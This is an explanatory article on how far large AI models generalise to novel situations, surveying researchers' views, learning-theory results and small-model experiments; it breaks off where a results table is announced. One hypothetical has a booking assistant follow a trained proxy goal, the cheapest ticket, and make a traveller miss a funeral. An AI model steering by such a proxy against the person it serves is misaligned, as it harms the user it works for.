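# How far the capabilities of large AI models carry over from training data to novel situations

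## What it means to generalise to a novel situation

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to do well on cases that were not in its training data. A spam filter, for example, is useful only if it can sort e-mails that its makers have not already labelled. For most of the field's history, researchers studied generalisation to new cases from the same source as the training data. Large AI models have made a more demanding kind important. Developers train them on an enormous range of text, images and practice tasks, and people then use them on a company's private software, a law passed last week or a machine that nobody has written about. Researchers disagree about how far competence carries over to such situations. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since "generalisation" can mean anything from coping with a misspelt question to mastering an unfamiliar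 trade.

### How developers make a large model

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer runs the model on a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, says pretraining typically uses about 30 trillion tokens, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. A person reading twelve hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read that much text.

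Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and successful behaviour becomes more likely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the process in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The model receives a problem, takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions or steps of thought, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the training procedure applies that one score to every step. Sutskever said nobody had to choose the data for pretraining, because the answer was "everything". Reinforcement learning, however, needs environments (practice settings with a task and a grader), and somebody has to decide which ones to build. He had heard that all the companies have teams for this.

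A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but it can still pick up a task from its prompt or from earlier in the session, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a user can paste in the fare rules of an obscure railway and the model may apply them correctly, but it will not retain them for the next session. Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer. ARC Prize (2025), a nonprofit that builds tests of progress towards artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI as broadly capable as a person), dates their arrival to 2024 and considers them as important as the invention of language models.

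An agent is a model that acts over many steps, through tools or in some environment. A harness is the software that supplies the model's memory, tools and instructions, and it can greatly affect performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of unfamiliar games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the gap to how much of its earlier reasoning the model could keep between moves.

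### The training distribution and five ways to leave it

A model's training distribution is the mix of situations that its training examples come from. For a current model, this mix includes the pretraining text and the reinforcement learning environments. A situation is out-of-distribution if it differs from this mix in a way one can state.

Statisticians write a situation as x, the right response as y, and their joint distribution as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). Here P(x) describes how often each situation comes up, and P(y | x) is the rule that links a situation to its right response. Either can change between training and use.

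Suppose a developer has trained a model to book rail journeys in one country, using millions of past requests that each involved at most two changes of train. Users could take the model outside its training distribution in five ways.

- New inputs under the same rule. Someone asks for a village station that never occurred in the data, or writes in dialect. P(x) has changed and P(y | x) has not, which statisticians call covariate shift.
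- A changed rule. The railway abolishes return tickets, so the same request now has a different right answer. This is concept shift, a change in P(y | x).
- A new combination of known parts. The model has booked bicycle spaces and it has booked sleeper trains, but never a bicycle on a sleeper. Success here is compositional generalisation.
- A longer instance. A traveller wants eleven changes across the whole country. Each leg looks familiar, but the model must keep track of more of them and has more chances to slip. Success is length generalisation.
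- A new domain. The owner asks the same model to schedule a hospital's operating theatres. Comparing options and checking a confirmation may still be useful skills, but nothing in the bookings data gives the rules.

Real situations often mix these. A rail strike brings odd requests, suspended rules and long detours on the same morning.

Unlike the others, the changed rule cannot be inferred from past bookings, however many there are, because return tickets ended only yesterday. The model has to get this information from its prompt or from a booking that fails, and then act on it despite a pattern that training has reinforced millions of times. A good result therefore depends on in-context learning at least as much as on what is stored in the weights.

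### Why novelty is a matter of degree

Each of the five departures can be small or large. An unseen village station on a known line is barely new, while an unseen railway with its own ticketing system is much newer. For this reason, the AI blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that generalisation is a spectrum and that "out of distribution" shouldn't be treated as a yes-or-no label. In this account, a model's place on the spectrum depends on how far a request is from what the model has seen and how hard its developers optimised it for nearby cases.

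The same post explains why keeping the exact test questions and answers out of the training data is no longer enough to make the questions new to a model. A developer who knows only a description of a test ("multi-leg bookings with a disability discount") can now commission or generate thousands of similar examples and train the model on them, so it is well practised even though the test items stay secret. Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, therefore has to include the presence of close variants as well.

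Sutskever thinks that something like this happens without anyone meaning to cheat. He told Patel that researchers want good scores on release day, so they take inspiration from the public tests when they design reinforcement learning environments. He had not measured this, but offered it as a possible explanation for why models that did very well on hard tests could, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

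An outsider could settle many of these questions by searching the training data, but the companies behind the leading models do not publish it. Outsiders have to argue indirectly that a test question is new to the model because it was written after the model was trained, kept private, or designed to resemble nothing else. Such arguments can rule out copying of the exact question, but they are much weaker at ruling out that the model trained on similar ones. Even people with full access to the data face a difficulty, because, according to Sutskever, it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data or to tell whether a given mistake comes from thin coverage there.

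It can be hard to tell how novel a task is for a model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. The model read the code of two apps that control the device, worked out how to set the key colours and read the knob, and wrote six games. As far as Mollick can tell, no public instructions for this exist, so the keyboard hack was probably new. But reading unfamiliar code to work out how a device communicates is a common programming exercise, and only Anthropic could look up how much the model had practised it.

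A model can also be prepared for a test through its harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI disputed one of its scores on ARC Prize's games, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet said general settings open to every customer are acceptable, but a harness made for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, is not. When a harness is made for the test, some of the credit for handling the new situation belongs to the engineers who wrote the harness.

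### Knowledge, steering and reliable action

Asking whether a model can "handle" a situation conflates three abilities, which the booking assistant illustrates. Knowledge is what the model can correctly state or predict, such as which trains run on Sundays or how often the 8.15 is late. Steering is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome, such as the traveller having a valid ticket for the right day. Reliable action is reaching that outcome on nearly every attempt, including when the website times out or the traveller changes her mind halfway. An assistant could answer every question about the timetable and still fail to complete a purchase. It could also complete nine purchases in ten, which would be good enough for a demonstration but too unreliable for travellers to use.

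The split between knowledge and steering follows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that two systems with the same information will tend towards the same predictions as they improve, because their predictions can be scored against the same reality. The outcomes they steer towards need not converge. For example, two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war want different outcomes, and no fact about the world makes either outcome correct.

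The claim about prediction has a mathematical basis. Suppose that the 8.15 is on time on eight mornings in ten, and that a trainer rewards the model in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened. Always answering "100% on time" scores 0.8 on average, while answering 80%, the true frequency, scores only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second product, but the conclusion is the same.) This reward therefore trains the model to be overconfident. If the trainer instead rewards the logarithm of the probability, a model that answers q scores 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 0.8. The total logarithmic score is also the same whether "on time and crowded" counts as one question or as two. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, no other rule has both properties, and developers do use logarithmic scores to train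 models to predict.

For steering, they cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which describes how it trades one outcome against another. Observations can show that the beliefs are wrong, but they don't determine the utility function. More data and computing power may therefore correct a mistaken prediction without anyone's attention, but nothing comparable moves a system towards the goals people intended.

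The booking assistant shows how a novel situation can expose this. Suppose its grader rewarded the cheapest valid ticket, which was what nearly every traveller in the training data wanted. Then a man writes that he must be at a funeral by noon, but the cheapest ticket would get him there at two. The model may predict the arrival time correctly and complete the purchase without error, yet still buy him the wrong ticket, because the cheapest ticket had almost always met the traveller's needs during training.

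The argument concerns the choice of destination and does not show that skill in steering transfers badly. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can teach a person to drive without knowing where she will want to go. They also deny that real systems contain separate modules for prediction and steering. Good prediction often takes planning, as when a physicist has to design an experiment and then revise the plan because the magnets are too weak. Experiments are needed to find out how well skill in steering carries over to unfamiliar settings.

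### The main positions

In 2019, Chollet proposed defining a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", in the formal version quoted by ARC Prize, rather than as skill itself. The measure accounts for priors (what the designers built in), experience (how much practice the system had) and generalisation difficulty (roughly, how far the tasks lie from that practice). If two booking assistants perform equally well, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. He discounts skill because developers can raise it with enough training data, which hides how well the system copes without that data. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

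He and Matthew Watson apply this to language models in a textbook that Mynavi News' *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (2026) quotes at length. They write that whether a model can solve a problem depends on how familiar the problem is, and not at all on how complex it is. In their view, larger models do better on tests that resemble memory tests, but the underlying limits remain, and future systems will need to combine pattern recognition with something more like step-by-step programs.

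GPT-6 Astra's results have since challenged that strong claim. Before Astra, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models were lost in ARC Prize's games, which come without instructions, because they relied on memorisation and retrieval. Astra then solved nearly all of them. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet responded that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI. His foundation still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* credits the model with "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not call it AGI.

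One objection to Chollet's approach is that his puzzles may be too narrow a test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a critical measure of learning new tasks from a few examples. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that a criterion built so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class. Even if so, Chollet's definition could still be sound.

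Sutskever argues that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He illustrated this to Patel with two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he said current models are like the first student, but even more extreme. He accepted that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, though their ancestors did neither, which suggested to him that humans have a better learning method. He expects that machines can have one too, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. This was an experienced insider's judgement in late 2025, before the models of 2026, and he offered no measurements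 to support it.

LeCun has argued since at least 2022 that language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence. Xataka reports him as saying that scaling them up will not get there, because they can store and retrieve huge amounts of information but do not invent new solutions. Xataka's account also says that by the age of four a child has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model ever trained. This seems to conflict with Sutskever's view that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and understands it more deeply, but only the first comparison counts sensory data. If sensory data is what matters, people may be more robust than models because their data is richer, and improving how models learn from text would do little to close the gap.

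Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, has campaigned for nearly a decade for systems with symbolic world models, explicit internal representations from which a system can work out the effects of its actions. In Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he calls the model impressive and says he has been vindicated, because Astra writes down compact symbolic descriptions of the games it plays. He says nobody yet knows how robust that ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble in open-ended real-world tasks. But if Astra came to build such models through training alone, with no symbolic machinery designed in, then the usual methods can produce what Marcus thought they lacked. OpenAI has disclosed too little about the system to settle this, and Marcus himself complains about the lack of disclosure.

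The prevailing expectation at the laboratories is more hopeful. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written of a coming "country of geniuses" in a data centre, a phrase LeCun dismisses as nonsense. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work on making a model do what people intend). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the creation of AGI. OpenAI has not formally claimed this. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a standard of performance, so a system that had practised every job in the economy ten million times could meet it and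 still do poorly on Chollet's measure. Mollick takes a position between these views. He calls the newest models "Jagged AGI", as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer but well behind people in some areas that are hard to predict.

Even if models do not learn as people do, wide enough training would leave few situations far from everything they have seen, provided that they can combine what they have practised and developers can train for any kind of task they can describe. shash42 grants much of this, and says that models cope with many new coding requests, especially those that combine familiar kinds. But the number of describable kinds of task grows rapidly as they combine, and each time a model masters one, people start using it for something else. On that account, developers will keep narrowing the gap between training and use without closing it, and how well models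 handle what training missed will depend on how quickly they can learn during use.

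## What theory says about going beyond the training data

Learning theorists have proved several results about when a model's abilities carry over to situations outside its training distribution. None of them predicts how a given large model will do on a given task, because real models only partly meet the assumptions. But they show what conditions would have to hold for a model to perform well in new situations, and why some departures from the training data are harder to handle than others.

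### Error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do in a new domain than in the one it learned from. Their theory covers models that sort cases into two classes. For example, a company trains a spam filter on the mail of its existing users (the source domain) and then gives it to a new user (the target domain). Each domain has its own distribution of inputs and its own rule for the correct labels. The filter has to pick its rule from a fixed class, such as all rules that add up weights for the words in a message. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as unlabelled examples accumulate, the result is:

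target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Here λ (lambda) is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve. Two rules may disagree more often on inputs from one domain than on inputs from the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates for any pair of rules in the class, so half of it lies between 0 and 1.

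Suppose the filter gets 5% of the old users' mail wrong, the divergence is 0.20, and some rule would get 1% wrong in each domain, so λ is 0.02. Then the filter's error on the new user's mail is at most 0.05 + 0.20/2 + 0.02 = 0.17.

The bound follows from combining three facts. On the new mail, the filter can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new mail exceeds their rate on old mail by at most half the divergence. On old mail, they disagree only where one of them is wrong.

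The bound becomes useless when the domains barely overlap. If some rule in the class can tell source inputs from target inputs without error, half the divergence is 1, and the model could be wrong on every new case without violating the bound. Ben-David and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they trained models on Amazon reviews of one kind of product and used them to judge whether clothing reviews were positive. With books or DVDs as the source, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. Models trained on more distant sources still made more errors, as the theory predicted.

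A high bound doesn't mean that the model will fail. The new user's mail may be easy to recognise because every message has her employer's footer, which may have nothing to do with spam. A more flexible class of rules also makes the divergence larger, because the maximum is over more pairs. Large neural networks can represent an enormous range of rules, so nearly any visible difference between training and use raises the bound. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the divergence may be hard to estimate and that the bound is practical only when each input has one definite label. A language model writing a legal letter is far from meeting that condition.

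Even so, the formula separates the difficulty of new inputs from the difficulty of a new rule. When the inputs change but the rule stays the same, the divergence rises, and broad training data can reduce it. Ben-David and colleagues extend the formula to several sources by measuring the target's distance from a weighted mixture of them instead of from each one. A mixture can resemble the target much more closely than any single source does, which is a reason to expect broader data to help where more data of the same kind would not.

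A changed rule raises λ instead. Suppose 30% of requests to the booking assistant are for return tickets, both before and after the railway abolishes them. Any rule that depends only on the request must be wrong about those tickets in one period or the other, so λ is at least 0.30. If the prompt includes the railway's announcement, a single rule can be right in both periods. But prompts with such an announcement may be rare in the training data, in which case λ is low but the divergence is high.

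Some engineers try to reduce the divergence by training a model to represent both domains alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a minimum value of λ for every such method, so making the domains look similar may not be enough.

A small amount of data from the target can also be more useful than any amount of related data. Using values close to those of the review data, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that a developer with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples should ignore the source data completely, even if it is unlimited, because its bias would outweigh the benefit of its volume. That calculation applies to a simple model that learns one rule from a weighted mix of source and target data. It may not hold for a large model that learns general features first and adapts later.

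### Why a learner needs built-in preferences

The bound assumes that the model has learned its source domain well, which itself requires assumptions as well as data. Suppose a learner has to work out which of four trains stop at a village. There are sixteen possible answers. Once it learns that the first three trains stop, two answers remain, because the fourth train either stops or doesn't. If all sixteen answers were equally likely at the start, no method can predict whether the fourth train stops more accurately than a coin toss.

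In 1996, David Wolpert proved one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which shows that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible two-class problems. People often cite such theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specialized learner, which would count against using a single model for everything.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible dataset, and nearly all possible datasets are noise. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones. But among random strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress far more than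 that, so a learner that prefers simple explanations has an advantage on the problems people care about.

Their experiments suggest that neural networks do have a preference for simplicity. They rearranged tables of data, on airline delays for example, into images and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network did well, even though it was designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, and in these they weren't. They also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from i × (i + 2). The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, produced simple repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

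A preference for simplicity can also explain why a network with more weights than training examples generalises. If a rule learned from n examples takes K bits to write down, then with 99% probability its error on new cases exceeds its training error by at most √((K ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n). For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and was trained on a million examples, this limit is about 0.06, however many weights it has.

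That guarantee applies to new cases from the same source as the training data. Goldblum and colleagues treat the failure of trained models on out-of-distribution inputs as a separate question, and a preference for simplicity can even cause such failures. For example, "buy the cheapest ticket", the rule that made a man miss a funeral, is simpler than "buy the cheapest ticket that gets the traveller there in time". If both rules fit the training data, a learner that prefers simplicity will choose the first.

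Networks may also be unable to learn some simple rules. Transformers, the design behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many programs that are short but take a long time to run. They may instead learn shortcuts that work on familiar cases and fail on others. Reasoning models can compute for longer by writing out steps, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that the length of text a model can take in still limits this computation.

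### Combining skills

Much of the hope for broad training is that a model that has practised many skills separately might handle a situation that needs several at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that larger models should get better at this. Their argument starts from the number of possible combinations. A thousand skills taken four at a time give 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24 combinations, or about 41 billion. If the training data cannot contain them all, a model that is competent across most of them must have combined some skills that it never saw together.

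Whether the training data could contain every combination of four skills depends on how many skills there are. LeCun puts pretraining data at 30 trillion tokens, which would make 30 billion passages of 1,000 tokens. If each passage used eight skills, it would contain 70 different sets of four, and the whole corpus would contain about 2.1 trillion. With only 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion possible sets of four. The corpus would cover these many times over if they were spread evenly, so a current model might well have seen nearly all of them. But Arora and Goyal have tens of thousands of skills in mind. Even 10,000 skills give about 416 trillion sets of four. The same corpus could cover at most 0.5% of them, so the counting argument works at that scale.

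The count doesn't show that models are competent with unseen combinations. To argue that they are, Arora and Goyal treat text as a collection of passages, each of which requires a random set of skills, and imagine testing a model with multiple-choice questions on each passage. A question might ask who "they" refers to in a sentence where the grammar leaves it open. Because the skills in each passage are random, a model that fails on only a small share of passages must have a low failure rate on most skills, whichever passages it fails.

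To extend the argument from single skills to pairs, suppose a model fails on 10% of passages, and its developer then makes both the model and its training data ten times larger. According to scaling laws, the measured regularities in how prediction error falls with size, this roughly halves the avoidable part of the error. (The rest is unavoidable because nobody could predict exactly what a writer will say next.) The larger model fails on 5% of passages. If the passages are joined two by two, at most 10% of the joined passages contain a failure. Each joined passage also contains random pairs of skills, so the original reasoning now applies to pairs, and the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs as the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold increase in both model and data extends the guarantee to sets of four.

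Arora and Goyal take the scaling laws as given, so they assume without explaining why that the model does well on fresh text from the same source. They also assume that failures on the questions closely track the avoidable prediction error, though they acknowledge that two models with the same prediction error can differ somewhat on language tasks.

Arora and Goyal's assumption that skills occur together at random is harder to accept, since tax law often appears with arithmetic but hardly ever with juggling. Their measure of competence is also an average over the text that people produce, so a model could fail at every combination of skills that writers never use without lowering its score. They say that the measure does not capture performance when the distribution of text changes. The theorem would therefore cover booking a bicycle on a sleeper train only if such requests occasionally appear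 in the source of the training data. An unseen combination can still be typical of that source, but the theorem gives no guarantee for combinations that are both unseen and unusual.

### What an agent that copes must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent already does well under many changes to its environment, and work out what it must have learned.

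The theorem concerns an agent that observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score. The decision affects the score but not the state of the world. A shift is an outside intervention on some part of the world, such as a signal failure, or a random mixture of such interventions, and the agent knows which shift has happened. If the agent's scores stay close to the best possible under every such shift, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. This model specifies which things affect which, and with what probabilities. It is exact if the agent always achieves the best possible score, and for small shortfalls its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except some where effects cancel exactly.

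The proof uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose the booking assistant must choose between two tickets. One depends on a tight connection and is worth 1 if the connection holds and nothing if it doesn't. The other is worth 0.5 either way. An observer tells the assistant that a strike will break the connection with probability q, and gradually raises q. If p is the chance that the connection holds without a strike, the best choice switches when (1 − q) × p = 0.5. If the assistant switches at q = 0.375, the observer can conclude that p is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. An assistant that had learned the wrong value of p would switch too early or too late, and so choose badly for some values of q. By intervening on other variables, such as the weather and the signals, the observer can also find out how they affect one another.

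More data of the same kind may not be enough to learn a causal model. Suppose records show crowded platforms and late trains on the same days. Crowds may delay the trains, or late trains may let crowds build up, and the records generally fit both explanations. Clearing the platforms would help only if crowds cause the delays. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new domains implicitly requires discovering causes, which is often impossible from observations alone. A language model may do better than this suggests, because people write about experiments and repairs as well as what they observe.

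Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result for agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current state, that the rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine P to within:

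√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.8 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 33, and at most 0.01 when n is 3,201. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one, n must be 65 sub-goals to give the same limit of 0.1. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a researcher could ask a robot either to press one button and then get a machine to restart more than r times in 100 attempts, or to press another button and then get at most r restarts. The first button it presses shows which option it is pursuing. If a competent robot switches buttons when r reaches about 80, the machine restarts in about 80% of attempts.

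Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

They also show that an agent can be perfect at goals for the next step without having learned any such model. Even a capable long-term planner may know little about rare events, because the possible error in its estimate of a small probability can be large compared with the probability itself. Novel situations often involve such events. An agent also needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in the same environment. For example, an assistant that can do many new jobs in a familiar office may still fail when the office changes its procedures.

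Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result about goals to agents that see only part of their environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to decisions that do affect the world.

However, having a world model does not make an agent competent. A beginner who knows the rules of chess has a perfect model of how each move changes the board, but she can still lose every game. Richens and Everitt prove that good decisions can be calculated from an accurate causal model, but an agent may have that model and never do the calculation. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent could learn a world model and still miss its goals because it plans badly.

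The theorems assume competence across a wide range of shifts or goals, so a handful of good test scores is not enough to infer a world model from them. Some small trained models do well on ordinary tests but lack a coherent world model, which is consistent with both theorems.

### How mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

An agent that acts over many steps can also leave its training distribution through its own actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed learners that copy an expert from recordings. Ordinary learning theory assumes that a learner will face situations drawn from the same distribution as its training data. This assumption fails for an imitator because its actions affect what it sees next. For example, a good driver rarely drifts to the edge of the road, so recordings of her driving contain little about how to recover from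 there.

Suppose the imitator makes a mistake on a fraction e of steps in situations the expert would have reached. With e = 0.01 and a task of T = 50 steps, if each mistake affected only one step, there would be Te = 0.5 bad steps on average. The imitator would still complete the whole task without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

But a mistake may lead to a state that is absent from the recordings, where nothing limits the error rate, and every later step may then be bad too. A slip on the first step could make all 50 steps bad, and a slip on the second could make 49 bad. The total number of bad steps can therefore grow as T²e, which here gives a limit of 25 out of 50. Even if one slip always ruins everything that follows, the average is only 10.9 bad steps. Doubling the length of the task raises that average to 37.2, whereas if mistakes stay isolated, the average only doubles, from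 0.5 to 1.

Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods in which the learner practises over several episodes while the expert gradually hands over control. The learner can then learn what to do in the situations its own mistakes create. If its error rate after this practice is still 0.01 in the states it reaches, it makes 0.5 mistakes per task on average. If it can also recover from each mistake within u steps, it takes at most uTe bad steps on average, which for u = 4 is 2 instead of a possible 25. This bound grows in proportion to T rather than T². Ross and Bagnell proved stronger guarantees for their methods than for plain copying, and reported better performance in two video games, a kart race and Mario Bros. If a mistake is irreversible, though, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, u can be as large as T, and the number of bad steps can again grow in proportion to T².

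Pretraining resembles plain imitation, in that a language model learns to continue text that people wrote but, in use, has to continue text it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it should reduce the compounding of errors, at least in the environments developers have built. In an unfamiliar environment, the model may be able to do every step but have no training in recovering from the ways things go wrong there. How much this matters depends on how much error the task tolerates and whether the model detects its mistakes. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but isolated mistakes would also cause this, so the fall alone is not evidence of compounding.

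## Small models trained on data the researchers made

Outsiders cannot search the training data of the leading models, so some researchers make their own training data. They write a program that generates artificial examples, such as scrambled strings of letters or routes across a map, and train a new model only on these. The model is usually a transformer, like a large language model, but far smaller. Because the researchers control the training data, they can leave out one combination of operations, or every route above a certain length. They then test the model on what they left out, so it cannot succeed by copying a solution it saw in training.

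The design also lets researchers change one property of the data at a time. For example, they can increase the number of tasks the training examples cover while keeping the number of examples constant. Nobody can do this with text from the internet, where more data nearly always means more variety.

### How many tasks a model has to practise

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how many tasks a model must see in training before it can pick up a new one from its prompt. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied each of eight numbers by its own weight and added up the results. The prompt contained up to 16 examples with some random noise in the answers, and the model had to predict each answer from the examples before it.

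The researchers drew a fixed number of rules at random and trained the model only on those. Their main model had eight layers and was trained on 128 million prompts. They then tested it on new rules drawn from the same source.

The researchers chose this problem because the best possible method for each kind of test can be worked out mathematically, so they could see which method the model's predictions resembled. If only the training rules can occur, the best method is to average those rules, with the ones that best fit the examples in the prompt counting most. A perfect memoriser would do this. If any rule can occur, the best method is ridge regression, a standard technique that works out the weights from the examples and keeps them from growing too large.

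With up to about 64 training rules, the model behaved like the memoriser, doing very well on familiar rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, it behaved more like ridge regression, and the effect of further training changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Over some range below that threshold, training on more examples of the same rules made the model's predictions less like ridge regression, and so worse on new rules. Above it, more examples of the same rules improved the model's predictions on new rules, even though memorising would have given a lower training error.

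The threshold was also low compared with the number of possible rules, so the model did not need to see nearly all of them. When the researchers raised the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, from roughly 16,000 rules to 33,000 and then 66,000, while the number of possible rules grew exponentially.

But all the new rules had the same form as the training rules and were drawn from the same bell curve. The test was more like giving the booking assistant a station it hadn't seen than asking it to schedule operating theatres. Raventós and colleagues also say it is unclear how to sort a large body of text into tasks and count them, so nobody can say which side of such a threshold a language model is on.

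### Which kinds of variety help

A model can answer every ordinary test question correctly and still rely on a shortcut. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) studied this with a pattern-completion task. The prompt gives an example such as "cat dog cat", followed by "sun moon", and the model must complete the second pattern to match the first. The right answer here is "sun". If the example is "cat dog dog", the right answer is "moon". The experiment used arbitrary tokens and models with about 90 million weights.

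To test whether a model represented the rule itself, Li and Webb recorded its average internal activity at the third token under each rule. They then subtracted one average and added the other while the model processed new tokens. If the model then gave the other rule's answer, it must have been using a representation of the rule that did not depend on particular tokens.

They ran this test as soon as each model reached 95% accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens the swap never worked, with 100 it worked 5% of the time, and from 500 upwards it worked nearly every time. Increasing the number of rules also helped. With 100 tokens, the swap worked 5% of the time in models that had learned two rules and 95% of the time in models that had learned ten. The models with small vocabularies eventually developed the rule, but only after much more training than they needed to answer correctly.

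Li and Webb then deliberately gave the models a shortcut. In training, half the tokens appeared only in the first role (like "cat" and "sun" above) and half only in the second. A model could then solve the task by learning which group the third token belonged to, without comparing it with the other two. In the test, they swapped the groups' roles, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, though they did well when the groups kept their roles. Models with larger vocabularies passed.

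This is likely because the shortcut requires the model to store a role for every token, while comparing tokens takes the same effort regardless of vocabulary size. With a large enough vocabulary, the general rule becomes the simpler solution, so a model biased toward simple solutions will learn it. The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb got similar results from a simpler network without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another.

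Varied training data can also have drawbacks. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) gave models 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden formula and had them write the formula. The researchers generated every valid formula with up to six operations, about 7 million, and could measure how similar any two were in how they were written and in the shape of their curves. From these formulas they built three training sets of a million each. One was spread evenly over ways of writing a formula (structure), another was spread evenly over shapes of curve (behaviour), and the last varied both. The table shows the share of formulas that models with two to eight layers got right on the first attempt.

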